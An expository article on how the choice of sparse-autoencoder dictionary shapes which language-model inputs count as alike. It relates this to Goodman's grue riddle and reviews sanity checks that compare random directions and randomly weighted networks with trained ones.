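# How the choice of feature dictionary changes which inputs count as alike

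## How shared features sort inputs into groups

Neural networks, including language models, process an input in layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input. In text, a position is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Interpretability researchers often want to know which inputs a network handles in the same way, but an activation contains hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. A common approach is to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list, called a feature dictionary, and then group inputs that share features.

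A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. It learns a list of entries called latents, and this list is its dictionary. Feature-based grouping sorts inputs by the latents they activate in common. The word "feature" is best reserved for a property that the original network represents, because researchers dispute whether latents match such properties.

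The same network can be described with different dictionaries. A longer dictionary tends to replace a broad latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting). A general latent can stay off on inputs where a more specific one has taken over its direction (feature absorption). Retraining with a different seed, the number that sets the random starting weights, produces a partly different set of latents. Two inputs can therefore share a latent under one dictionary and none under another, which leaves open whether the groups are a property of the network or of the dictionary chosen to describe it.

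Researchers already use such groups. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, took 30,000 snippets from The Pile, a large text corpus, and grouped chosen snippets with those whose sets of active latents were most similar. They describe one cluster as being about political conferences, but besides a United Nations summit and a NATO meeting, it contains a panel on natural beauty and Microsoft's chief executive at an innovation festival. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) clusters documents using only latents whose labels resemble a phrase the analyst chooses, so the analyst states explicitly in what respect documents count as alike. The paper reports that this method found groupings that ordinary text embeddings missed.

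### Activations, directions and bases

An activation with $n$ numbers is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length 1, and the inner product of the activation with it measures how far the activation extends in that direction. A basis is a set of directions used as coordinate axes. The obvious basis gives each number, or "neuron", its own axis, but other bases are possible.

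The axes used to describe a model's activations are sometimes arbitrary. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could multiply a model's word embeddings by an invertible matrix $M$ and put $M^{-1}$ into the next weights. The model would compute exactly what it did before, but with different axes. They call such a basis non-privileged. In other layers the architecture does single out the neurons, typically because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Much SAE work concerns the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) saw little reason to expect features there to line up with neurons, as they explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

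If features do not lie along the axes, the working assumption is that they lie along other directions. The standard illustration is arithmetic with word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. The second assumption, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks that had to represent five known features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it kept more of them, no longer all at right angles.

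Superposition makes features interfere with one another, but it works as long as they seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the inner product of any two is $-1/2$. If one feature is active with strength $t$, reading along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the feature perfectly. If all three are active with equal strength, the vectors add up to zero, and no method can tell that input from one with no features at all.

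In such a layer, $n$ axes are too few to give every feature its own coordinate, so the description needs more directions than the layer has dimensions. Many different sets of directions can then describe the same activations.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, they are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}(f) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

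The first equation is the encoder. For each latent $i$, it takes the inner product of the activation $x$ with that latent's row of weights, adds an offset, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most values to zero. The result, $f_i(x)$, is how strongly latent $i$ fires. The second equation is the decoder. It multiplies each active latent's decoder direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by $f_i(x)$, sums the products, and adds a constant to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$.

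Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of latents, and $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between lower error and fewer latents.

Three SAE variants differ in $\sigma$ and in the penalty. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the latents' strengths, which also shrinks them all. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation, zeroes the rest, and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes values below it, and penalises the number of active latents.

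Dictionaries can be very large. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

The standard loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts. It has no term for grouping inputs, for meaning, or for what the network later does with the activation, so any groups are a by-product. Bricken and colleagues said this leaves open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, though they thought that finding similar latents in different models was some evidence that networks are really composed of features.

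### Firing sets and overlap

The firing set of latent $i$ is the set of all inputs on which it is active:

$$F_i = \{x : f_i(x) > 0\}.$$

For text, "input" here means a text together with the position at which someone reads the activation. Each firing set is a group of inputs. An input with 32 active latents belongs to 32 groups, so the groups overlap heavily. Together they cover every input that activates at least one latent. Likeness is not transitive, since $x$ may share a latent with $y$, and $y$ with $z$, while $x$ and $z$ share none.

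Researchers usually measure the overall similarity of two inputs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on at least one. If one input activates latents 3, 17 and 40 and another activates 17, 40 and 95, they share two of four latents, so their Jaccard index is 0.5.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran 300 sentences in several forms through Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, using SAEs with 16,384 latents, of which an average of 10 to 20 were active. The same Serbian sentence in Latin and in Cyrillic letters had a mean overlap of 0.73 across the model's layers. The mean overlap was 0.63 for an English sentence and its English paraphrase, 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. Two inputs with 15 active latents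 each need three or four in common to reach 0.13, so sharing one latent is weak evidence of any likeness that a reader would recognise.

Small changes to an input can also move it out of many groups. Bolik and colleagues compared the latents active on a noun in a bare sentence with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives, as with "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20 and 60 percent of the noun's original latents. A TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents, so some loss is unavoidable when new ones switch on. This limit does not fully explain the effect, which also appeared in SAEs without it.

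Even with one dictionary, the groups depend on which activations are counted. Karne uses the activation at the last token of a sentence. Bolik and colleagues pool the active latents of all the tokens in a word. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) counts only the strongest few latents of a pooled vector as active, so its measured overlaps cover only those latents.

Each latent in a dictionary has a firing rule and a decoder direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that latents from two SAEs can match exactly on one and not at all on the other, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Two latents with the same direction never fire together if one covers half the inputs on which the direction matters and the other covers the rest. It is also possible for two latents with perpendicular directions to fire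 together every time. So a high cosine similarity between decoder directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) does not show that two latents sort inputs in the same way.

### Three inputs under two sets of axes

Even in two dimensions, which inputs count as alike depends on the chosen directions. For example, three inputs might have activations $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0.8,0.6)$ and $C=(0,1)$, with a coordinate counted as "on" when it exceeds 0.5. The same three points can also be described with the axes turned by 45 degrees, along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$.

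| Input | Standard axis 1 | Standard axis 2 | Turned axis 1 | Turned axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The standard axes give the groups {A, B} and {B, C}, while the turned axes give {A, B, C} and {A}. Turning the axes doesn't change the distances, which are 0.63 from A to B, 0.89 from B to C, and 1.41 from A to C. But it raises the overlap in active coordinates from zero to one half for A and C, and from one half to complete for B and C, although B is closer to A than to C. The groups also depend on the cut-off for counting a coordinate as active. If any value above zero counts, B joins A in the second group on the turned axes.

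Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree turn in an example where each of two features starts with its own neuron. After the turn, both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. The mixed responses in this case come from the choice of coordinates.

An SAE's choice of axes is not entirely arbitrary, because its loss is lower for some axes than for others. Suppose each pair of axes serves as a dictionary of two latents, with values of 0.5 or less set to zero. The standard pair rebuilds all three points exactly. The turned pair loses B's 0.14 and C's −0.71, for squared errors of 0.02 and 0.5, while using the same total of four active latents. Training would therefore favour the standard axes over the turned ones. It would favour even more a dictionary of three latents pointing at A, B and C, with only the strongest allowed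 to fire. This dictionary rebuilds every point exactly with one latent per input, but no two inputs share a latent, so a lower loss does not by itself mean better groups. Gao and colleagues note the general case, in which an infinitely large dictionary with $k=1$ reconstructs perfectly but has no interesting structure.

One can compare raw activations without a dictionary, using distance or cosine similarity, neither of which changes under rotation. Bolik and colleagues tested how well different similarity measures recover human categories such as "bird". In many of their settings, the best score from SAE overlap was below the best score from cosine similarity on the model's embeddings. However, distance and cosine similarity only measure how close two inputs are, and don't identify a property the inputs share, which is what people want when they reason from one input to another.

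### From tested inputs to untested ones

The usual reasoning is that if a model behaved well on the tested inputs where latent $i$ fires, it should also behave well on the untested inputs where $i$ fires. Some inference of this kind is hard to avoid, because nobody can test a language model on every input.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the model has been tested only on A, and passed. The standard axes group A with B but not with C, so the result is evidence that the model will pass on B, but has no bearing on C. The turned axes group all three together, so the result extends to C as well, although neither the model nor the test has changed. One dictionary can also support opposite predictions, because groups overlap. Suppose the model passes on A and fails on C. On the standard axes, B shares one latent with A and the other with C, so there is reason to predict a pass on B and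 reason to predict a failure.

The argument can also fail at an earlier step, by misjudging which inputs are in the group. People seldom look at a latent's whole firing set. Instead they read a short label written by another language model after it has seen the texts that activate the latent most strongly. Karne treats this label as an implicit prediction about texts the labeling model never saw. To test such predictions, he selected latents that had labels describing content and fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then checked whether they also fired on the Serbian version. They missed the Serbian up to four times as often as they missed an English rewording. They also missed Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as Serbian in Latin script, although a fixed rule converts one script into the other. Karne acknowledges that the factor of four is probably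 too high because he selected the latents using English and Russian, but the comparison between scripts does not have this problem. Cunningham and colleagues found a simpler example, a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes but misses many of them, including some in contractions like "don't", where other latents fire instead.

Running the SAE on the untested input avoids this kind of mistake because it shows whether the latent fires there. But it doesn't give a reason to expect inputs that share the latent to also share the behaviour.

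## Grue and bleen: Goodman's case for dependence on language

Long before anyone trained an SAE, philosophers asked when a shared property supports a prediction. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman observed that if one piece of copper conducts electricity, the next piece probably will too, but if one man in a room is a third son, that gives us no reason to think the man beside him is one. He called a predicate (a word or phrase that is true of some things and false of others) projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones.

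In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that past regularities aren't guaranteed to continue. Goodman accepted this and asked, more narrowly, what distinguishes the regularities people rely on from those they ignore, when both fit the evidence equally well. He called this the new riddle of induction (induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones). He answered that the difference lies partly in the language people have used.

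### Two generalizations from the same emeralds

The definitions of grue and bleen depend on a future time $t$. A thing is grue if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before $t$ and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is green. A thing doesn't have to change colour to be grue. Some later writers use a version in which things change colour at $t$, but the riddle is essentially the same.

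Suppose that, before $t$, people have examined 1,000 emeralds and all of them were green. All 1,000 were also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore each have 1,000 instances and no exceptions. But for every emerald that nobody examines before $t$, the first implies that it is green and the second that it is blue.

Probability theory doesn't remove the tie. If $E$ is the evidence from the 1,000 emeralds, Bayes' rule gives

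$$\frac{P(\text{all green}\mid E)}{P(\text{all grue}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{all green})}{P(E\mid \text{all grue})}\times\frac{P(\text{all green})}{P(\text{all grue})}.$$

Both generalizations imply that every emerald examined before $t$ is green, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and examining more emeralds before $t$ doesn't change the odds. One can give "all emeralds are grue" a very low initial probability, but then the reason for preferring "all emeralds are green" has to come from something other than the examined emeralds.

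Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points out that much of this was not new. Writers on induction already knew that a pattern can continue in many ways, and in 1874 William Stanley Jevons gave examples of number patterns that hold for a while and then fail. Norton thinks the new part was Goodman's argument that the two descriptions are perfectly symmetrical, so any rule favouring green would favour grue equally.

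### Why the date and the simpler definition don't help

Many readers object that grue is a trick, because its definition mentions a time and the ordinary meaning of "green" doesn't. Goodman's reply was to begin with the other pair of words. Write $T$ for "someone examines it before $t$". Then

$$\text{grue} = (T \text{ and green}) \text{ or } (\text{not } T \text{ and blue}),$$

$$\text{green} = (T \text{ and grue}) \text{ or } (\text{not } T \text{ and bleen}).$$

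The second line is as correct as the first. For people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" would be the odd word whose definition mentions a time. We also can't defend "green" by saying that green things examined before and after $t$ are really the same colour, while grue things are not. Speakers of the other language could have their own word for "same" that applies to grue things on both sides of $t$.

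Richard Swinburne based the objection on how people test whether a word applies, rather than on how the word is defined. A person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date or the stone's history, but needs that knowledge to tell that it is grue. This difference is real for observers with human eyes, but it is a fact about those observers and doesn't follow from the definitions, which are symmetrical.

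Measuring simplicity by the length of a definition has the same problem. In English, "green" is one word and "grue" needs a long phrase, but in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the lengths are reversed. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, describes a general form of this trick. One can write any theory, however complicated, as $\Xi = 0$, where $\Xi$ is a new symbol that stands for all the theory's assumptions together. The theory then has a single short assumption. Counting the kinds of thing that a theory postulates is no more reliable, because one can invent a single kind that includes all the others.

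Kolmogorov complexity, a more careful measure of simplicity from computer science, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount. This limit is useful for very long descriptions, but it can easily be larger than the difference between two short hypotheses such as "all green" and "all grue", so which one counts as simpler can still depend on the language.

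### Similarity and the ugly duckling theorem

Another natural reply is that unexamined green emeralds resemble the examined ones more than unexamined blue ones would. The "ugly duckling theorem," which the physicist Satosi Watanabe published in 1969, makes this reply harder to defend. It implies that if similarity is the number of classes that two things share, and every possible class counts, then a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

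An example needs only three stones, P, Q and R. P is green and is examined before $t$. Q is green, R is blue, and neither is examined before $t$. Three stones form eight possible classes, and the words already introduced name almost all of them.

| Class | Description |
|---|---|
| no stones | both green and blue |
| P | examined before $t$ |
| Q | bleen |
| R | blue |
| P, Q | green |
| P, R | grue |
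| Q, R | not examined before $t$ |
| P, Q, R | stone |

P and Q share two classes, "green" and "stone". P and R also share two, "grue" and "stone". Q and R share "not examined before $t$" and "stone". If we also count the classes that exclude both members of a pair, every pair agrees on four of the eight classes, so the pairs are still tied.

In general, any two of $n$ objects share $2^{n-2}$ classes, because a class that contains both can include or leave out each of the other $n-2$. With 30 objects, every pair shares 268,435,456 classes.

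Some pairs of objects are more similar than others only if some classes count for more than others. If only "green", "blue" and "stone" count, P shares two classes with Q and one with R. If only "grue", "bleen" and "stone" count, P shares two with R and one with Q. So one can't use similarity to choose between the vocabularies without first choosing which predicates count, or at least how much each counts. The theorem doesn't show that every choice is as good as every other. Someone who thinks green is a genuine property and grue is not will refuse to count all classes equally, but must then explain what makes a property genuine.

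### What might single out the right predicates

Goodman thought that induction requires a choice of categories. Goodman (1984) later wrote that a valid inductive argument needs "right categorization" as well as certain formal relations among its sentences. A category is neither true nor false, but a wrong one makes the induction invalid even if its conclusion is true.

Goodman's test for the right categories was entrenchment, meaning how often people have used a predicate, or another predicate true of the same things, in past predictions. When the evidence supports two conflicting generalizations, he prefers the one with the better entrenched predicate. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has almost none. But everyone who successfully predicted before $t$ that an emerald would be green could have predicted, just as successfully, that it would be grue. Entrenchment therefore separates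 the two words by how often people used them, not by how well they worked. Scorzato adds that the rule gives poor results in science, because an old theory with many ad hoc corrections would be better entrenched than a simple, accurate new one. It is also unclear how to count past uses, for instance whether thousands of quick experiments at home outweigh one at the physics laboratory CERN that took twenty years to prepare.

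W. V. Quine answered in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that green things form a natural kind and grue things don't. He traced people's first sense of kinds to an inborn sense of similarity, and suggested that natural selection had favoured animals whose sense of similarity led to successful predictions. But before $t$, an animal that expected grue things would have made the same successful predictions as one that expected green things, so selection could not yet have favoured either. Quine also thought that science revises the inborn kinds. Scorzato doubts that this gives an independent test of which kinds are natural. It is hard to say why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like words, except that it appears in our best theories. If that is the reason, scientists can't use naturalness to choose the words for their theories.

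David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), made naturalness independent of anyone's habits or biology. On his view a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and things that share them are objectively alike. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. This would solve the problem about simplicity by picking out one language in which to measure it. But nobody can observe naturalness, so a speaker of the grue language could claim that grue is more natural than green, and no emerald examined before $t$ would count against the claim. Even a vocabulary of natural properties doesn't exclude bad theories, since, as Scorzato notes, one can use it to state a crude law followed by a long list of exceptions.

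Peter Gärdenfors represents properties as regions of a similarity space, whose axes are dimensions such as hue or size, and proposes that natural properties are convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the axes are the wavelength of the light a stone reflects and the time when someone first examines it. A green stone at 530 nanometres, first examined one year before $t$, is grue. A blue stone at 470 nanometres, first examined three years after $t$, is also grue. The point halfway between them is at 500 nanometres and one year after $t$. A stone there is bluish green rather than blue, so it is not grue. Grue is therefore not convex in this space, while green is.

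Whether a property forms a convex region depends on the axes, however. If we redraw the space so that green and blue change places for every stone that nobody examines before $t$, grue becomes a single convex region and green splits into two pieces. Gärdenfors therefore has to explain why the original axes are the right ones. Human perception may justify them for colour, but it helps less with scientific concepts that nobody perceives.

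Frank Jackson and Peter Godfrey-Smith looked instead at how people obtain their samples. Jackson's *Grue* (1975) compares the emeralds with lobsters. Someone who has seen only cooked, red lobsters, and who knows that they would not have been red without cooking, cannot use them as a reason to expect raw lobsters to be red. The examined emeralds likewise give no reason to expect unexamined ones to be grue, because they would still have been green if nobody had examined them before $t$, which would have made them bleen rather than grue. Godfrey-Smith's *Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003) connects this with ordinary statistical practice. Researchers distrust a sample if collecting it affects whether its members have the property under study, and whether an emerald is grue depends on whether anyone has examined it.

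An advantage of this answer is that it uses a precaution scientists already take. Its weak point is the claim about what would have happened if nobody had examined the emerald. A speaker of the grue language could insist that the emerald would still have been grue, and therefore blue. Goodman thought that judging such claims was essentially the same problem as deciding which predicates are projectible. The lobster argument works because people know what cooking does to lobsters. The emerald argument likewise requires knowing what examination does to a stone, which people can only learn from earlier inductions.

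### A recent proposal based on measurement

Scorzato combines Gärdenfors's idea of convexity with a measure of simplicity. He applies convexity only to the results of direct measurements. A single direct thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 °C, but never "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C". Suppose someone measures the colour of a newly found emerald very close to $t$, with some uncertainty about both the wavelength and the time. On a plot of colour against time, the possible values fill one box. In terms of grue and bleen, the box splits in two, because green counts as grue just before $t$ and as bleen just after.

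One could try to build a device that detects grue directly. Scorzato argues that it would have to report a larger box than the original one, and so be less accurate, or else rely on new laws of physics with an additional measurable quantity. In the second case the theory needs more assumptions. He then defines the complexity of a theory $M$ as

$$\mathcal{C}(M) = \min_{M' \equiv M}\ \text{length}[P(M')],$$

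where $P(M')$ is the list of assumptions in a formulation $M'$. The minimum covers only formulations that are logically equivalent to $M$ and also allow the same measurements with the same precision. Rewriting a theory as $\Xi = 0$ usually fails the second condition, because no instrument gives a single value for $\Xi$ with a convex range of error.

Missing records cause a similar problem, which doesn't depend on fundamental physics. Long after $t$, a person who finds a green emerald in a drawer can't tell whether it is grue or bleen unless someone recorded when it was first examined. Scorzato makes the same point with the joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could hide the special assumption about these people by defining "$\Xi$-people" as everyone except them and saying that $\Xi$-people rarely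 lie. But scientists could use this term as accurately as "people" only if every survey on any subject recorded whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld.

The proposal finds a difference between green and grue that doesn't come from counting words. However, each theory can have its own direct measurements, as long as their errors are convex, and the case against an accurate grue detector depends on current physics, which people learned by induction in the usual vocabulary. Scorzato accepts that he hasn't shown that predictions about green will come true. He aims to describe how scientists choose among theories, and he regards any demand for a guarantee of success as a return to Hume's problem.

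### When two vocabularies describe the same facts

Norton argues that complete symmetry would remove the conflict. In physics, two descriptions that look different often describe the same thing. For example, adding a constant $K$ to the gravitational potential everywhere, so that $\phi' = \phi + K$, changes every value of the potential but doesn't change how anything moves, because motion depends only on differences in potential. But being able to translate one description into another doesn't prove that they describe the same thing. Changing the sign turns the formula for the gravitational potential of a mass, $-1/r$ in suitable units, into the formula for the electrical potential of a positive charge, $+1/r$, yet masses attract each other and like charges repel.

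To see what a complete translation would involve, Norton imagines that at $t$ every length and duration doubles and every mass halves. Apart from gravity, the laws of physics keep the same form and constants. An emerald that reflected green light, at 550 terahertz, now reflects infrared, at 275 terahertz. But clocks, prisms and colour samples have all changed to match, so no experiment could reveal the difference. Norton concludes that the expanded world is most likely the ordinary world described in different units. Someone who thinks the two worlds really differ has to appeal to a fact that neither description can express.

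He treats a completely translated grue science in the same way. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" could then both be true, each in its own total description, just as an object can be both 1 inch and 2.54 centimetres long. Induction would not have failed if it supported both.

In ordinary cases the symmetry is incomplete. An emerald first examined after $t$ will either match an old green colour sample or not, so the two generalizations make different predictions about the same observation. Norton says that people can then also use facts from outside the definitions. Gems of one type generally have the same physical properties, including colour, and no such regularity holds for properties constructed like grue. He grants that this fact itself needs support from further inductions in gemmology and chemistry. He claims only that this is the old difficulty of justifying induction,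 and that Goodman's symmetry adds nothing to it.

### Three questions for any pair of vocabularies

The arguments about grue suggest three questions to ask when two sets of colour words, or two dictionaries of latents, group the same things differently.

"Green" and "grue" agree on observed cases but disagree on new ones, since they put the same 1,000 observed emeralds in one group and differ only about the rest. Inches and centimetres also agree about new cases, so the choice between them makes no difference. "Green" and "heavy" already disagree about many observed stones, so it may be possible to tell from the evidence which word gives better predictions.

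"Green" and "blue" can be defined from "grue" and "bleen", and vice versa, provided that both languages can also express "examined before $t$". Goodman's replies about dates and simplicity need this symmetry. It is absent when one vocabulary is coarser than the other, because the coarser one loses information. Someone who knows the exact shade of a stone can say whether it is dark or light, but someone who knows only that it is dark can't recover the shade.

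A fact outside both languages might favour green and blue over grue and bleen, or the reverse. It could concern what instruments can measure, which properties depend on how people collected the sample, or similar things that people have already studied. Calling green a natural kind is not enough by itself, because a speaker of the grue language can say the same of grue. The fact has to make a difference that speakers of both languages could check, such as whether a stone from a newly opened mine matches a colour sample kept in a drawer since before $t$.

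## Readable groups from random directions and untrained networks

An obvious theme among the inputs that activate a latent, such as deadlines or kindness, does not by itself show that the network sorts inputs by that theme. Researchers have tested this inference by looking for readable groups that training could not have produced. They found such groups first along random directions in trained networks, and later in networks with random weights.

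### Random directions in image networks

A common way to study an image network is to pick one neuron, or unit, and look at the images that activate it most. If $\phi(x)$ is a layer's activation for image $x$, these are the images with the largest $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $e_i$ is the axis of unit $i$. To test whether single units deserve this attention, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, so that every unit contributed to the score, and looked at the top images again. They did this for a network that classifies handwritten digits and for AlexNet, an early network for recognising objects in photographs, using images that neither network had seen in training.

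For one unit in the digit network, the highest-scoring images were 0s, 5s and 6s with a round lower stroke. For one random direction, they were nearly all 5s. The photographs that scored highest along random directions in AlexNet also seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that individual units are no better than random directions for this kind of inspection, and suggested that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations.

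However, they judged the images by eye and didn't count how many directions looked coherent. They looked at only about ten images per direction, and acknowledged that this doesn't explain what happens on other inputs. Trained networks tend to give similar activations to similar images, so it isn't surprising that the few images that score highest along almost any direction look alike.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues counted pixels instead of judging units by eye. They assembled images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They then computed the Jaccard index between these regions and those people had labelled with each concept, counting pixels across the whole collection. A unit counted as a detector for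 its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share eight pixels.

Bau and colleagues then took the 256 units of one late layer in a version of AlexNet that recognises places, and applied a random rotation $Q$ to the activations, so that each new axis mixed all the old ones. The number of detected concepts fell by 80 percent, and by less under smaller rotations. If readable concepts lay along most directions, the number should have stayed about the same.

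The next layer can undo the rotation, as with the change of axes that Elhage and colleagues described, so the network's outputs need not change. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the upper layers on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it, so a layer can lose most of its readable axes with little effect on accuracy.

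Zhou and colleagues' examples help reconcile the count with the earlier result. The top images for one random mixture of units consistently showed heads, but over the whole collection the mixture matched heads less well than the best single unit did. Szegedy and colleagues could not have noticed this difference from the top images alone.

The count misses any concept absent from the labels, so an axis that detects an unlabeled concept can score badly. The 80 percent loss is good evidence about AlexNet's units, but it doesn't show that the directions an SAE learns are special too, because AlexNet's architecture singles out its units' axes, unlike the residual stream of a language model.

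### Random directions in sparse autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, similarly compared ordinary SAEs on two trained language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. A "frozen decoder" SAE keeps its random decoder directions throughout training. A "soft-frozen decoder" SAE can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. A "frozen encoder" SAE keeps the random directions it uses to read the activation and learns only the firing threshold and the decoder.

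The readability test covered 200 latents from each SAE. A language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to guess which of 100 texts activated it. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The ordinary SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

These two numbers overstate how well random directions work. A soft-frozen direction can be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction that training selects. The learned part is substantial, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude. The encoder is also free to learn which inputs each latent fires on.

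The frozen encoder is closer to the experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, because random directions largely determine which inputs it groups together. About 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7. Random directions give far fewer readable groups than learned ones, but 30 percent of a dictionary of 73,728 latents would still be about 22,000 groups. An analyst who looks through a long dictionary for good examples will find many, even if the dictionary has learned nothing about the network's own features.

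Korznikov and colleagues tested whether people can use latents to edit a model's answers. They copied selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still completing other facts about Paris correctly. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and SAEs with decoders frozen at random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Training the decoder clearly helped, but the edits often worked with random directions too. A large enough set of random directions can combine to make many different changes to an activation, so a successful edit doesn't show that the network uses those directions individually.

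### Networks with random weights

The networks in all these experiments were trained, so their activations had learned structure even when the directions were random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, removed that structure as well. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions used the models' weights from before training. Others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the trained token embeddings.

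They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. The word "small" had a different vector each time it appeared, so the network received no consistent information about which word it was.

Most of the SAEs were TopK SAEs with $k=32$ and 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether marked tokens in other texts activated the latent. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a correctly marked text gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues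 found in one-layer models.

The control's latents were unreadable even though its weights were trained. In this experiment, readable labels depended more on each token having a consistent vector than on the network having learned anything.

Heap and colleagues suggest how this could happen. Suppose the token vectors already have a sparse structure, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and only a few entries of $z$ are active for any token. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not which entries of $z$ are active for each token, so an SAE can still find groups of tokens. In small simulations, random networks with nonlinear layers also preserved this structure, and sometimes seemed to add to it. The simulations don't show which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

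The readable groups from random networks are often very simple. One latent in a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the token "Stark" in all of its top texts, which were about Starkville in Mississippi, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and the film character Tony Stark. The automatic label instead described people or entities with authority over something.

To measure how narrow such groups are, Heap and colleagues used the entropy

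$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its top texts. A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in randomised ones it tended to stay lower. High entropy is not enough by itself, since the control's unreadable latents also had it. But only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels well. A group like that is better evidence of learning than a group of texts containing the same word.

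Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely repeat their analysis on a randomised network, and measure how abstract the latents are as well as how readable they are. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They also note that a random network performs a basic computation, since it passes on information about its input, and that an SAE may describe this computation correctly.

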